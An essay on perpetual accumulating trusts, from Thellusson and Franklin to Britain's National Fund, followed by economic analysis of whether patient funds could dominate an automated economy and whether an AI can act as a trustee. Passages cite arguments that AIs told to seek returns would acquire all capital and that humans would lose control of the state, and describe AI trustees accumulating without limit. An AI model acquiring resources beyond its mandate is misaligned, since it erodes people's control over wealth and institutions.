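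*Methuselah Trusts, Compound Interest, and the Silent Legacy of Jonathan Holdeen* attributes the shortfall to legal fees, and identifies the case as the inspiration for the endless lawsuit in Charles Dickens's *Bleak House*. Fees alone cannot easily explain the shortfall. Even if the estate had doubled, it would have grown by only 1.1% a year, nearly four percentage points less than the expected 5%. On an estate of £600,000, fees would have had to exceed £23,000 a year for six decades to account for that gap. The trustees also had estates to run, and rents on land probably fell short of the 5% forecasters assumed.

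### Franklin's gifts to Boston and Philadelphia

In 1785 the French writer Charles-Joseph Mathon de la Cour published a satire about Fortunate Richard, a play on Benjamin Franklin's character Poor Richard. Fortunate Richard leaves a small sum to compound for up to 500 years and plans ever grander uses for it. Franklin took the idea seriously. Philanthropy Roundtable's *What “Miracle of Compound Interest”?* credits Mathon de la Cour as the source for the two gifts Franklin added to his will in June 1789, ten months before he died.

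Franklin left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia. Managers in each city were to lend the money at 5% to married craftsmen under 25 who had completed an apprenticeship there. Each borrower could take between £15 and £60, had ten years to repay it, and needed two respectable citizens to guarantee the debt. The fund would help young craftsmen while the interest increased the sum available for later borrowers.

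At 5%, £1,000 becomes about £131,500 in a century. Franklin rounded this down to £131,000. The managers would then spend £100,000 on public works, such as bridges and baths, and lend out the other £31,000 for a second century. He multiplied this by 131 to get £4,061,000, of which the city would receive £1,061,000 and the state £3 million. He made no plans beyond that, "not presuming to carry my Views farther".

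The forecast assumed that all the money was always on loan, that every borrower repaid and that the managers worked for nothing. At £60 each, a fund of £131,000 would also need at least 2,183 loans at once, and one of £4,061,000 nearly 68,000. Finding that many borrowers was more plausible in Franklin's day than it seems now, since skilled craftsmen made up 47% of the people on Philadelphia's tax list in 1772, according to Yenawine's *Benjamin Franklin and the Invention of Microfinance*. Franklin also allowed Boston to lend any surplus to neighbouring towns.

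Some of the loans worked as Franklin had hoped. Charles Wells, a bricklayer, borrowed $100 in 1808 and became mayor of Boston in 1831 (Schwartz 2009, *Ben Franklin's Gift that Keeps on Giving*). But demand dwindled as the fund grew. According to the Massachusetts court opinion in *Franklin Foundation v. Attorney General* (Wilkins 1960), nearly all of the Boston fund was on loan for the first few years, but less than 6% was by 1836 and less than 1% by 1866. The managers made their last loan to a craftsman in about 1886. Applicants struggled to find guarantors, and apprenticeship was dying out.

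From about 1819, Boston's managers instead bought debts that fell due within five years, and from 1827 they placed most of the fund with the Massachusetts Hospital Life Insurance Company. It stayed there until 1931, when they moved it into a range of securities. Philanthropy Roundtable's remark that Boston "played the stock market" in the first century is therefore misleading.

#### What the two funds earned

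Boston received $4,444.44 in 1791. For the payout due in 1891, the managers took $298,602.04, or 100/131 of the capital, following Franklin's proportions. The whole fund must therefore have been worth about $391,000, having grown by 4.6% a year. Franklin had projected a rate less than half a percentage point higher, but over a century that difference left the fund a third smaller than he expected.

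The payout left about $92,600 to compound again. When the second term expired on 30 June 1991, the fund held about $4.65 million, according to *Franklin Foundation v. Attorney General* (Greaney, 1993), a later ruling from the same court. The fund grew 4.0% a year over the second century.

Philadelphia's fund had only about $100,000 in 1890, by Schwartz's estimate. The city did not divide it until 1907, when it held $172,350. Of that, $133,076 went to the Franklin Institute, a centre for science education. The remaining $39,000 or so grew to about $2 million by 1990. The fund therefore grew by about 3.2% a year before the payout and 4.8% a year after it.

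Yenawine (1995), in *Benjamin Franklin's legacy of virtue*, puts the combined value of Franklin's Boston and Philadelphia funds at $6.5 million in 1991, compared with a forecast of $36 million. Without the payouts, and at the same rates of growth, the Boston fund would have held about $19.6 million and the Philadelphia fund about $8.8 million.

Boston's lead came entirely from the first century. A difference of 1.4 percentage points a year makes one fund almost four times as large as another after 100 years. Schwartz reports that Philadelphia officials diverted large sums to cover the city's debts, but that Boston officials also spent some of the money on favoured building projects, so diversion cannot be the whole explanation. Boston's long arrangement with the insurance company probably explains much of the difference, because it kept money earning interest when no craftsman wanted to borrow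 it.

These rates are not adjusted for inflation. American prices were about the same in 1891 as in 1791, so nearly all of Boston's growth in the first century was real. In the second century, prices rose roughly 15-fold while the fund grew 50-fold, so its purchasing power only about tripled. The American economy grew by around 6% a year over that period, before adjusting for inflation, and the fund shrank relative to the economy to roughly an eighth of what it had been after the payout.

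#### Attempts to take the money early

Four generations after Franklin's death, his heirs asked courts in both cities to give them the funds, arguing that English common law did not allow such a trust. They lost, but the City of Boston Archives' *Guide to the Franklin Fund records* notes that their suit delayed Boston's payout until 1894. The city and the state then argued over how to use the money. In 1904 the steel magnate Andrew Carnegie offered to match the fund, which had grown to $408,396.48, according to History News Network's *After His Bequest to Boost the Laboring Class*. Boston used both sums to build a technical school, which opened in 1908.

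In 1958 the Massachusetts legislature voted to end the trust early and use its remaining capital for the school's benefit, if the state's highest court agreed. The school's managers argued that the trust had lost its purpose because nobody could make Franklin's loans any more. The court refused. It reasoned that Franklin had also meant to give large sums to the city and the state after 100 and 200 years, and that the trustees could still do so, even if the final sum would be far below the estimate. The court suggested that the managers could probably find a charitable use for the income in the meantime.

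In 1978 the same court advised against a bill that would have promised the money to Boston University. When the term ended, the school tried to revive the 1958 law and lost again, and the money went to the city and the state.

This protection is striking because the loans had been the best answer to the charge that Franklin's funds merely hoarded money. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court accepted that answer in the James case, but few Boston craftsmen had borrowed from the fund since the 1830s. The managers later found new borrowers, and by the time of the 1993 ruling, three-quarters of Boston's fund was again on loan. Schwartz describes how the two trusts had widened their lending to cover academic and technical study.

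### Holdeen's plan to replace taxes

Jonathan Holdeen, a New York lawyer who made millions from property, proposed that governments build up funds, which he called "cumulative endowments", until the investment income could replace taxes. Between 1945 and 1955 he set up five trusts, lasting from 500 to 1,000 years, to demonstrate the idea for Pennsylvania. He also created a 1,000-year trust for Hartwick College in New York State, due to mature in 2936. *Methuselah Trusts* quotes a 1961 warning in *The New York Times* that the gift to the college "could ultimately shatter the nation's financial structure".

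The deed of the first Pennsylvania trust required the trustees to pay a growing share of the income to the Unitarian Universalist Association, a religious body. They were to pay one five-hundredth in the first year, two five-hundredths in the second, and so on. The trustees added the rest to the capital, which the state would receive in 2444.

The rising payments would have greatly reduced the final sum. A trust that starts with $1 million, earns 5% a year and pays nothing out would hold about $39 quadrillion after 500 years. Under Holdeen's schedule, the growth rate in year *n* is 5% × (1 − *n*/500), which falls steadily to zero, and the same trust would end with about $214 billion.

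If prices rose by 2% a year, the $214 billion would buy only as much as $10.7 million did at the start. The fund would grow in real terms for about 300 years and then shrink, because by then the trustees would be saving too little of the income to keep up with prices. A fund of that size could not replace a state's taxes. To do that, Holdeen needed higher returns, more starting capital or the 1,000-year version. If payments rose by a thousandth of the income each year instead, $1 million would become about $47 quadrillion before inflation, several hundred times what the world now produces in a year.

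Courts ended Holdeen's experiment after about three decades. He had chosen Pennsylvania over his home state because he hoped its judges would be more willing to approve the plan. He named his daughter and son as trustees, and after his death in 1967 they asked a Philadelphia court whether the accumulations were valid. The court applied the reasonableness test from the James case and found them invalid. By one estimate the trusts had passed $12 million, but Roberts, who wrote the Pennsylvania Supreme Court's 1979 opinion, noted that the record did not show how much Holdeen had put in, so nobody can calculate the rate of growth from the opinion.

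By then hardly anyone defended the full plan. The trustees conceded that the trusts should not accumulate income for their whole terms and asked the court to "prune" the scheme. The state wanted the income already saved, so it argued that the ruling should apply only to the future. Roberts answered that a period of 500 or 1,000 years was either reasonable from the start or never reasonable, so the saving had been invalid since the day Holdeen created each trust.

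Holdeen had directed that any income the trustees could not lawfully accumulate should go to the Unitarian Universalist Association. The court followed this instruction, so Pennsylvania, which Holdeen had hoped to free from taxation, received none of the accumulated income. The Hartwick trust also stopped compounding and now pays the college about $450,000 a year.

### Britain's National Fund

Gaspard Farrer, a retired partner in the London bank Barings, avoided Holdeen's legal problem because Parliament changed the law for him first. In 1927 he offered £500,000 towards clearing Britain's national debt, which borrowing for the First World War had raised from about £0.6 billion to more than £7 billion. He wanted a trust to save the money and publish its accounts every year, because he thought other rich men would add to a fund they could see growing.

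Officials feared that private trustees with so much to invest might distort the financial markets. They also knew the plan might break the rules on perpetuities and accumulation. The High Court ruling by Zacaroli (2020), in *Attorney General v Zedra Fiduciary Services (UK) Ltd & Ors*, explains how Parliament solved the legal problem. Parliament considered a 100-year limit but rejected it. The 1927 law instead let a trust for reducing the national debt accumulate for whatever period its deed set, unless the Treasury refused the gift within three months.

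Barings signed the deed in January 1928. It required the trustees to keep adding income to the fund until the fund could clear the entire debt, alone or with other money set aside for the purpose. In a national emergency they could release part of the fund early, but they had to keep a substantial part for clearing the debt.

The fund performed well. Its market value in 1928 was £536,384, and by late 2021 it had about £600 million. Some of the growth came from a bequest of more than £400,000 by Lord Dalziel, who died in 1935. Ignoring that gift would suggest a return of almost 8% a year. If *g* is the yearly growth factor, the two main gifts must satisfy

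£536,384 × *g*⁹⁴ + £400,000 × *g*⁸⁶ ≈ £600 million

The fund therefore grew by about 7.3% a year. British prices rose roughly 60-fold over the period, so the real return was between 2.5% and 3% a year. The fund slightly outgrew the British economy, which expanded by a little under 7% a year in money terms.

The fund continued after its trustee, Barings, collapsed in 1995, and the trusteeship passed to Barclays and then to a company called Zedra, according to Serle Court's *Attorney General v Zedra Fiduciary Services Ltd*.

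But the debt grew too, from about £7.6 billion in 1928 to £2,004 billion in July 2020, or 6.2% a year. The fund grew only from 0.007% to 0.026% of the debt. At those growth rates, it would have needed about another 800 years to catch up. Expert witnesses agreed that Farrer's hope had been reasonable in 1928, when government policy was to pay off the debt and past returns looked high, but that by 2020 the chance of success was "vanishingly small". The last year in which Britain ran a surplus large enough to pay its interest and retire some debt was 2001–02. Few other rich people had followed Farrer's example, and gifts had stopped in the 1980s.

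The Attorney General went to court in 2018 to have the money used. Relatives of Farrer and Dalziel claimed it for the two men's estates, arguing that the charitable trust would begin only when the fund was large enough to clear the debt, which would never happen. Zacaroli rejected this argument in 2020, holding that Farrer had given the money to charity immediately and postponed only its use. The original purpose had since failed, so the court could choose a new one under the cy-près doctrine.

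#### Repay a little debt, or fund other charities?

Zacaroli considered two proposals in the second ruling, *HM Attorney General v Zedra Fiduciary Services (UK) Ltd* (2022). The Attorney General wanted to pay the £600 million towards the debt, which had reached £2,277.6 billion. The trustee wanted to move it to a new trust for general charitable purposes across the United Kingdom.

The trustee had the better case on what the money could achieve. Its barrister called repaying government debt "a futile, symbolic gesture". Its expert, the economist Martin Ellison, calculated that repaying £600 million would save £5.6 million a year in interest after inflation, enough to spend an extra £1.19 on each primary school pupil. The government expected to borrow £183 billion in the year of the hearing, so it would borrow the repaid amount again in a little over a day.

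Zacaroli acknowledged that this was a strong point but preferred the Attorney General's plan, because it was closer to what Farrer had tried to do. English law treats any gift towards the national debt as charitable, however small. A branch of the British Legion, the veterans' charity, had once given the fund less than £3. Zacaroli also rejected the argument that the money should benefit future generations, because nearly a century had passed and the trustee's own barrister conceded that the future had already arrived.

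The Court of Appeal upheld the decision in 2023, when the fund had about £550 million, according to Radcliffe Chambers' *Zedra Fiduciary Services (UK) Ltd v Attorney General [2023] EWCA Civ 1332*. *CRND receipts and payments accounts* (Commissioners for the Reduction of the National Debt, 2026) shows that the government account for such gifts received £585.1 million from all donors in the year to March 2025. Nearly all of it presumably came from the National Fund. On 9 January 2026 the government cancelled £607.4 million of its own bonds. The money came from the fund, according to Laleye's *UK turns to 100-year-old fund to pay off £607million of national debt* (2026).

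### Why none of them kept going

Thellusson and Franklin chose end points certain to arrive, and the courts let their trusts run to the end. Holdeen chose dates so distant that nobody with an interest in the money could expect to live to see them. Farrer chose a target that depended on how much future governments borrowed, which no trustee could control. Judges stopped the accumulation in both Holdeen's and Farrer's funds and put the money to use.

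People tried to get the money early in every case. Thellusson's family, Franklin's heirs and relatives of the National Fund's donors all sued. Most of these challenges failed, but the challengers' chances improve over time because they need to win only once. The founders also lost supporters. Holdeen's children would not defend his full plan, and the National Fund's trustee agreed that the fund's main purpose had failed.

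Poor returns did more damage to Thellusson's and Franklin's funds than to Farrer's National Fund. The National Fund grew fastest before adjusting for inflation, helped by a century of high inflation. After inflation, Franklin's Boston fund did better in its first century, earning about 4.6% a year from interest alone. No government confiscated any of the four funds, but they operated in two unusually stable countries, and the comparison leaves out funds that vanished early.

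The growth rates in the table are not adjusted for inflation. The rates for Franklin's funds combine the periods before and after the first payout, and the National Fund's rate takes Dalziel's bequest into account.

| Fund | Start | End | Years | Growth a year | Why accumulation ended |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Thellusson | £600,000 (1797) | Little more (1859) | 62 | Probably under 1% | The measuring lives ended and the heirs took the estate |
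| Franklin, Boston | $4,444 (1791) | $4.65 million (1991), after a payout of $299,000 | 200 | 4.3% | The 200-year term expired |
| Franklin, Philadelphia | About $4,444 (1791) | About $2 million (1990), after a payout of $133,000 | 199 | 3.9% | The 200-year term expired |
| Holdeen, Pennsylvania | Unknown (1945–55) | Over $12 million (by 1979) | Up to 34 | Unknown | A court held the accumulation unreasonable |
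| National Fund | £536,384 (1928), plus over £400,000 in 1935 | About £600 million (2021) | 94 | 7.3% | The debt outgrew any realistic hope of repayment, and a court redirected the money |

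## Could a patient fund come to own most of an automated economy?

Britain's National Fund earned 7.3% a year for almost a century and still ended with a negligible part of the country's wealth, because the British economy grew nearly as fast. To own a large part of an economy, a fund must grow faster than everyone else's wealth for a very long time. Some economists think advanced AI could make this easier by raising the return on capital and weakening the forces that have limited old fortunes.

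### How a fund's share grows

Let r be the fund's net return after payouts, fees and taxes, and let g be the growth rate of the world's total wealth. If the fund starts with a share s₀ of that wealth, its share after t years is

s(t) = s₀ · e^((r − g)t)

where e is about 2.718 and both rates compound continuously. Only the gap between r and g matters. A fund that earns 20% in a world whose wealth grows by 20% gains nothing on anybody.

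Suppose a fund starts with $10 billion in a world with $500 trillion of wealth. It owns 0.002% of the total and must multiply its share by 500 to reach 1%. The natural logarithm of 500 is about 6.21, so if r exceeds g by two percentage points, the fund needs 6.21 ÷ 0.02, or about 311 years. With a gap of ten points, it needs about 62 years. The National Fund outgrew the British economy by only about half a point a year, and at that pace reaching 1% would take more than 1,200 years.

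A fund that spends nothing grows faster than total wealth because other owners spend. In an economy where all income comes from capital and everyone earns the same return, total wealth grows only by the part of the return that owners do not consume. If the return is 4% and owners consume half of it, total wealth grows by 2% a year, while the fund grows by 4%. If the return is 20% and owners consume half, the gap widens from two percentage points to ten. Higher returns therefore help the thriftiest owner most, even one who invests no better than the rest. In today's economy people also save out of their wages, which makes total wealth grow faster and narrows the gap.

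The formula fails once the fund is large, because the fund is itself part of the total. As its share rises, its own growth pulls g up towards r. With a constant gap of two points, the formula would have the fund owning the whole world after 541 years and twice the world 35 years later. A better version compares the fund with everyone else's wealth, which grows at a rate h:

s/(1 − s) = s₀/(1 − s₀) · e^((r − h)t)

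If the fund's wealth grows two percentage points a year faster than everyone else's, the fund will own half of the world's wealth after 541 years and 99% after about 770.

A fund of that size would also change the return it earns. In *Dreamtime Finance*, published on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson predicts that trusts that keep accumulating after their founders die would, "unless stolen", come to dominate the world economy and push interest rates down sharply. Lower rates would slow the fund's growth in dollars, but its share of the economy could still rise, because other owners would also earn less and might have less reason to save.

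### Do the most patient end up with everything?

Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, asked what would happen if families lived for ever and differed in how patient they were. Economists measure impatience by a discount rate, the yearly rate at which someone marks down future satisfaction. A family whose discount rate is below the interest rate gains by waiting, so it saves, and its spending rises over time. A family whose discount rate is above the interest rate borrows or runs down its wealth, and its spending falls.

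Ramsey reasoned that such an economy can settle only when no family wants to change its spending any further. Society would then be divided into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level". The thrifty are the patient families, and bliss is his term for an income so high that more would not make them any better off.

Under a common assumption about how satisfaction rises with spending, a family that lives off its capital and has a discount rate of 2% spends 2% of its wealth each year, while one with a rate of 4% spends 4%. The more patient family's wealth therefore grows two percentage points a year faster, whatever the interest rate. If both families start with the same wealth, the patient one is about seven times as rich after a century. A fund that spends nothing behaves as if its discount rate were zero, so its wealth grows faster than either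 family's.

The economist Robert Becker proved a version of the conjecture in 1980. In his model, households cannot borrow against their future wages, so debt cannot reduce anyone to subsistence. The model has one steady state, in which the most patient household owns all the capital and everyone else lives on wages. This outcome would be far more drastic if wages became a trivial part of income than it would be in an economy like the present one, where most income is still wages.

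These results require the strong assumptions that households last forever and never become less patient, that everyone earns the same safe return, and that nobody taxes or confiscates the winner's wealth. Real families quickly break the first assumption, since a thrifty founder may have spendthrift grandchildren. A perpetual trust comes much closer to Ramsey's immortal family, provided that trustees follow its deed and courts enforce it.

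New arrivals can also change who ends up owning the capital. In *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, Bouché and Pakhnin (2025) add people who enter the economy with no wealth and no provision from existing families. Even when capital and labour replace each other fairly easily, the model has two possible outcomes: the most patient own all the capital, or less patient people keep some of it. Public debt, a tax on wages or a subsidy to capital moves the economy from the first outcome to the second. Most modern states have at least one of these, so patience may not be enough to acquire all the capital.

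The theory also provides little information about timing. Ramsey, using a simpler version of the model, warned that an economy might take centuries to reach equilibrium, or might approach it without ever getting there.

### How much risk should a patient fund take?

A fund that saves every dollar it earns can still lose everything on bad investments. In 1956 the researcher John Kelly worked out how much a gambler should stake to make wealth grow fastest in the long run. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and a gambler can bet on heads repeatedly, winning or losing the amount staked.

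Staking everything on each toss gives the highest average winnings, but the first tail ruins the gambler, and only about one in 27,000 survives 20 tosses. A typical gambler who stakes half each time loses about 3% of their wealth per toss. Kelly's rule is to stake 20% of current wealth. The typical gambler then gains about 2% per toss, more than with any other fixed fraction, because the rule maximises the geometric average return.

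In a simple version of the rule that Hanson describes, investors divide their money among assets in proportion to each asset's expected share of future payoffs. Someone who expects land to make up 30% of the world's wealth in the distant future would put 30% of their portfolio into land, whatever land costs today.

*Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) reviews what happens when investors with different rules for saving and betting trade with one another. An investor who saves at least as large a fraction of wealth as anyone else and bets according to the true probabilities has the fastest expected growth in wealth share. If only one investor does this, that investor eventually owns everything. Irrational investors can drive out perfectly rational ones who follow other rules.

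The result can fail when people cannot insure against, or bet on, every possible event. Wildly optimistic buyers may then push prices so high that better-informed investors spend their money now instead of investing it, and their wealth dwindles away. A trustee whose deed forbids spending could not do that, but it would still have to buy at the inflated prices.

Kelly's rule also does not protect against dangers to the trust itself. An investor can limit the risk from a share by holding less of it, but a trust cannot limit how much of its wealth a hostile court or government might threaten.

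### Why capital accumulation used to correct itself

The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow from generation to generation, because the rich save more and earn higher returns, until wars or spendthrift heirs interrupt the process. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the Stanford economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel say they think he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future.

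They argue that in the past, each new piece of capital earned less as owners accumulated more capital per worker. A worker with two hands, for example, gets less use from a third hammer than from the first two. Workers also became scarcer relative to equipment, so their wages rose. An owner who saved a lot raised their own income but lowered other owners' income by even more.

Whether this happens depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily firms replace labour with capital when relative prices change. In a standard model where σ is constant,

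capital income ÷ labour income is proportional to (K/L)^((σ − 1)/σ)

where K is the amount of capital and L the amount of labour. Suppose capital receives 40% of all income, and capital per worker then doubles. If σ is 0.5, capital's share falls to 25%. If σ is 2, it rises to about 49%. Accumulation corrects itself when σ is below 1 and feeds on itself when σ is above 1.

Most of the evidence suggests that σ is below 1. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. They add that inventors have mostly tried to save labour, which suggests that labour was the scarce input. Capital's share of income in rich countries has stayed between about 20% and 40%. The only evidence they find for Piketty's view is a dip in capital's share in Britain and France in the mid-twentieth century, when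 both countries had relatively little capital. They give several other possible explanations for the dip.

A compounding fund in such an economy slows its own growth. As it and other savers accumulate more, each dollar earns less and workers can save more out of their wages. One small fund has a tiny effect, but many together have a significant one, and a fund that came to own much of the economy would face the full effect.

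### What full automation would change

Trammell and Patel use "full automation" to mean that machines can produce every good and service, or a close substitute for it, and that capital is abundant. People might still work and even earn high wages. But an additional robot would be useful without an additional worker, and robots could build more robots. Returns could then stay high as capital accumulated, and capital's share of all income would approach 100%.

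Automation would affect both terms in the share formula. Trammell and Patel expect interest rates many times higher than 5%, which would raise r. Savings from wages, which now let people without inherited wealth build some, would become a negligible part of total saving. People who already owned capital would start far ahead. The richest 1% of American households hold 54% of household-owned public shares, and the poorest half hold about 1%.

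If everyone then saved the same fraction of income and earned the same return, inequality would settle at a very high level. Trammell and Patel think it would keep growing instead, since some people would save a larger fraction than others and large investors would earn higher returns than small ones. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) uses a similar mechanism, adapted from a 2022 model by Moll, Rachel and Restrepo in which automation widens wealth inequality through the gap between returns and growth.

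Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that AI may raise capital's share of income but doubts that the share will approach 100%. That would happen only if machines replaced people perfectly in every task, or if the return on a new machine, however many already existed, stayed above the rate at which machines lose value plus the return that savers demand for waiting.

Rapid progress raises the return a new machine must earn, because next year's hardware makes this year's obsolete. If AI equipment loses 30% of its value a year and savers want a 3% return, a new machine must earn 33% a year. If returns fall below that, perhaps because land or energy runs short, people stop adding to the capital stock. Capital's share of income might then level off at 70% or 80%, with workers receiving the rest.

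Albrecht's point is a strong argument against a forecast that wages will become negligible, but a weaker one against the idea that a patient fund could own most of the capital. The 3% in the hurdle is the return ordinary savers want for waiting, and a fund that never spends doesn't need it. When the net return settles at 3%, ordinary savers stop accumulating, but the fund keeps buying. This lowers the return slightly, and less patient owners start to sell. The process ends in Becker's steady state. A fund could therefore own nearly all the capital even if workers still earned a substantial income, as long as they did not save enough to compete with it.

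Trammell has since questioned the assumption about labour too. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay he wrote for a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers goods that people value partly because a human provides them, such as live concerts. In one example a person's satisfaction is

10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K stands for machine-made goods and L for human services. Machine-made goods can provide ten times as much satisfaction in all, but people tire of them. With human services fixed at one unit, workers receive about 9% of spending when K is 1, 52% when K is 5 and 99% when K is 10. Machines become so plentiful that their products are almost worthless, and people spend nearly everything on the banjo player.

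He still thinks labour's share will probably approach zero. Listening to a banjo player takes time, and machines may offer much better ways to spend it. Other things may also stay scarce, such as natural beaches, or stay valuable because people use them to compete, such as weapons and lawyers. Some owners may never tire of what capital can buy, and just one of them could drive capital's share of income to 100% by accumulating enough of it. A fund with an open-ended mandate could have the same effect if it kept finding uses for its money.

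### Why trusts might gain ground

Heirs who spend too much have been one of the main limits on family fortunes. A family that squanders its money today can recover through work, but Trammell and Patel point out that under full automation it would have almost no way to recover. Parents would therefore have a stronger reason to stop their descendants from spending the capital.

They expect people to invest more in "commitment technology", meaning ways of binding oneself or one's heirs to a plan. Family trusts already do this to some extent, and AI agents may be easier to commit to a policy than people are. (Whether an AI would keep to a founder's instructions for centuries is a separate question.)

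Trammell and Patel also expect foundations and charitable trusts to receive a growing share of income, especially those that spend slowly. The American rule that private foundations pay out about 5% of their assets a year would do little to slow their growth. At a return of 30%, a foundation that paid out 5% would still grow by about 25% a year.

In their account, most wealth ends up with owners who start rich, save the most, invest in a roughly Kelly-like way and can commit to continuing. A well-drafted perpetual trust could meet every requirement except the first, which depends on the founder. Starting wealth matters because the fastest-growing companies increasingly stay private, and small investors cannot buy their shares. In the United States, private firms' share of corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%. A $10 billion fund could probably invest in such companies, but a $1 million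 fund probably could not. Skill at picking investments would matter less, because anyone with the same budget could buy the same AI advice.

#### New assets and old fortunes

*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (Beren, 2024) draws the opposite lesson from the Industrial Revolution. Landed aristocrats began it with most of Europe's capital and political power but lost their dominance over the next one or two centuries, in many countries without violence. Factories and railways earned far more than farmland. The people who built them often started with a small loan and grew by reinvesting their profits, which gave landowners little chance to buy in. Peter Thellusson's trustees had orders to put his fortune into land from 1797, which was the wrong time to buy it.

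A trustee with wider powers could try to own a little of everything. Beren doubts this is possible during an economic upheaval, when most of the growth comes from new firms. An index fund holds established companies, and no fund can buy a stake in every start-up. Founders also know more than investors about what their firms are worth, so they can keep a good part of the gains.

If existing owners lose 1% of their share of the economy to newcomers in every round of growth, and a round lasts a year, their share halves in 69 years. For a fund, this loss works like a fee that takes one point a year off r − g. The $10 billion fund with a two-point advantage would then need about 620 years to reach 1% of the world's wealth, instead of 311. If the loss exceeded two points a year, the fund's share would shrink, although its wealth in dollars might still become enormous.

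Trammell and Patel have a partial answer. New fortunes go to founders today because investors cannot own a founder. Once the entrepreneurs are machines, investors can own them outright and pass them on, so this source of turnover in wealth disappears. The argument applies to a patient fund only if the fund buys its share of those machines and the machines do not end up owning themselves.

#### Would the AIs own the capital?

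Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, agrees that extreme inequality follows from Trammell and Patel's assumptions but thinks several of them are unlikely to hold, including the assumption that humans will remain the main owners of capital. If the law lets AIs own property, he argues, the best returns will go to AIs instructed to seek them, and those AIs will end up with all the capital. He finds it funny that Trammell and Patel count charitable trusts as a growing class of owner but not AIs. Mowshowitz also endorses a reply by the AI researcher Jan Kulveit, who expects the human share of capital to fall to zero and humans to lose control of the state as well.

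This is the most damaging objection to the idea that human heirs will live off old fortunes, but its implications for a dead founder's trust are less clear. A trust whose AI trustee reinvests nearly everything is already much like the AI fortunes Mowshowitz has in mind, except that its money must eventually go to beneficiaries or a purpose. An AI that owned its capital outright would have nobody to pay, so it could outgrow the trust. If the law continued to bar AIs from owning property, trusts and companies might be the nearest substitute for AI ownership, and Mowshowitz's argument would then be a reason to expect AI-run trusts to do well.

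The objection also depends on how those AIs use their wealth. An AI that spent freely on its own projects would accumulate wealth more slowly than a trust that spent less, just as an extravagant heir would.

### Who would want the surplus?

Wealth might collect in a few hands because some owners are more patient than others, and also because some would keep finding uses for more of it after others had enough. Many human wants are satiable, meaning that extra resources soon stop satisfying them any better. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that in a world millions of times richer than ours, most resources would go towards whichever preferences are slowest to reach their limit.

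Suppose someone gets ln(c) units of satisfaction from spending c million dollars on themselves, and 0.01 units from every million that goes to some cause, however much the cause has already received. They should spend the first $100 million on themselves and give away the rest, because beyond that point another million spent on themselves adds less than 0.01 units. They would therefore give the cause nothing from a budget of $50 million but 99% of a budget of $10 billion, even though they care about it only slightly.

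MacAskill and Moorhouse give some weight to the hope that the cause would be helping others, since a person can eat only so much but can always feed more people. They also point out that selfish wants can be limitless. A person might want ever more years of bliss, copies of themselves, galaxies or shrines to their own image, or simply a bigger art installation than a rival has. Giving by today's billionaires offers little support for the hope. They hold about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5% real return, and they give away around $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return.

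The same reasoning applies between people. People with modest wants have little use for the surplus and may let others have it without asking much in return. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a division in which people with common-sense values get the Milky Way, and utilitarians who want as much total happiness as possible get all the other reachable galaxies. Each group would see the result as close to ideal, though one would hold vastly more than the other.

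An AI agent with an open-ended mandate would be an extreme case of an owner that never has enough. Ramsey's thrifty families stop saving when they reach bliss, and a rich heir may lose interest in growing richer. But an AI trustee told to educate as many children as possible, or to build as many monuments to the founder as the fund can pay for, would have no such stopping point. Its instructions would be enough to keep it accumulating, even without human desires. A trustee with a fixed mandate would drop out of the competition once its task was done.

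Competition among open-ended funds would also favour purposes that require less spending. A fund for schools must eventually spend money on them, and that money stops compounding, whereas a fund instructed only to grow never has to spend anything. Given long enough, the growth fund will own more, unless a court intervenes, as Pennsylvania's courts did with the James and Holdeen trusts.

A single fund would probably not come to own most of the economy. If other funds, families and AIs were equally patient and earned the same return, they would all take wealth from the impatient, but none would gain on the others. Suppose these owners, including the $10 billion fund, start with $10 trillion between them. The fund then has 0.1% of the group's wealth, and it will still have 0.1% when the group owns the whole world. To own most of the economy, the fund would have to save more or earn more than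 every rival for centuries, or start out as one of the largest.

### Is there enough time?

Slow accumulation can decide who owns the future only if other events do not decide it first. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that patient savers will not have time to overtake other owners if people make the most important decisions soon and those decisions last. A treaty on who may use the resources of space is an example of such a decision.

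Suppose governments agreed on one 50 years after the $10 billion fund began, and divided those resources in proportion to wealth. Even with a ten-point advantage throughout, the fund would by then own about 0.3% of the world's wealth and get the same share of the resources. With a two-point advantage, it would get less than 0.01%.

In *Machine intelligence and capital*, Christiano says he thinks there is a good chance that the distribution of resources shortly after human-level AI arrives will have very long-lasting consequences. If so, a founder who wanted to influence the distant future would do better to be rich when it arrives than to leave a small fund with perfect instructions. A fund that began compounding now would have only the years until then to increase its share.

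MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that patient owners could gain control of the future much faster through trade than by saving. People who care mostly about the next few decades might sell them claims to distant resources for very little. But a claim on something centuries away is worth buying only if somebody will still be there to enforce it.

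## Can an AI be a trustee under current law?

An AI cannot be a trustee in England or the United States, because a trustee must be a legal person and an AI system is not one. But an AI can already make many of a trustee's decisions in practice, if a human or a company holds the office and follows its recommendations. Most of the legal difficulty is in determining who is responsible for those decisions.

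### Why a trustee must be a legal person

Legal persons, which include human beings and companies, can own property, make contracts and go to court in their own names. In *Could Artificial Intelligence Allow Settlors to Guide and Control Trusts Forever*, the estate-planning lawyer Murphy (2025) writes that most American states allow only individuals and certain entities, such as banks and trust companies, to serve as trustees. Software can't be a trustee in those states because it is neither an individual nor one of those entities.

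The requirement exists because a trustee holds legal title. If a settlor tried to transfer shares to an AI, the registrar would have no owner to record.

A trustee also owes duties, which courts enforce strictly. In a 1726 English case, a trustee held the lease of a market for a child. The landlord refused to renew the lease for the child, so the trustee took it for himself. The court made him give up the profits, even though the child could not have had the lease.

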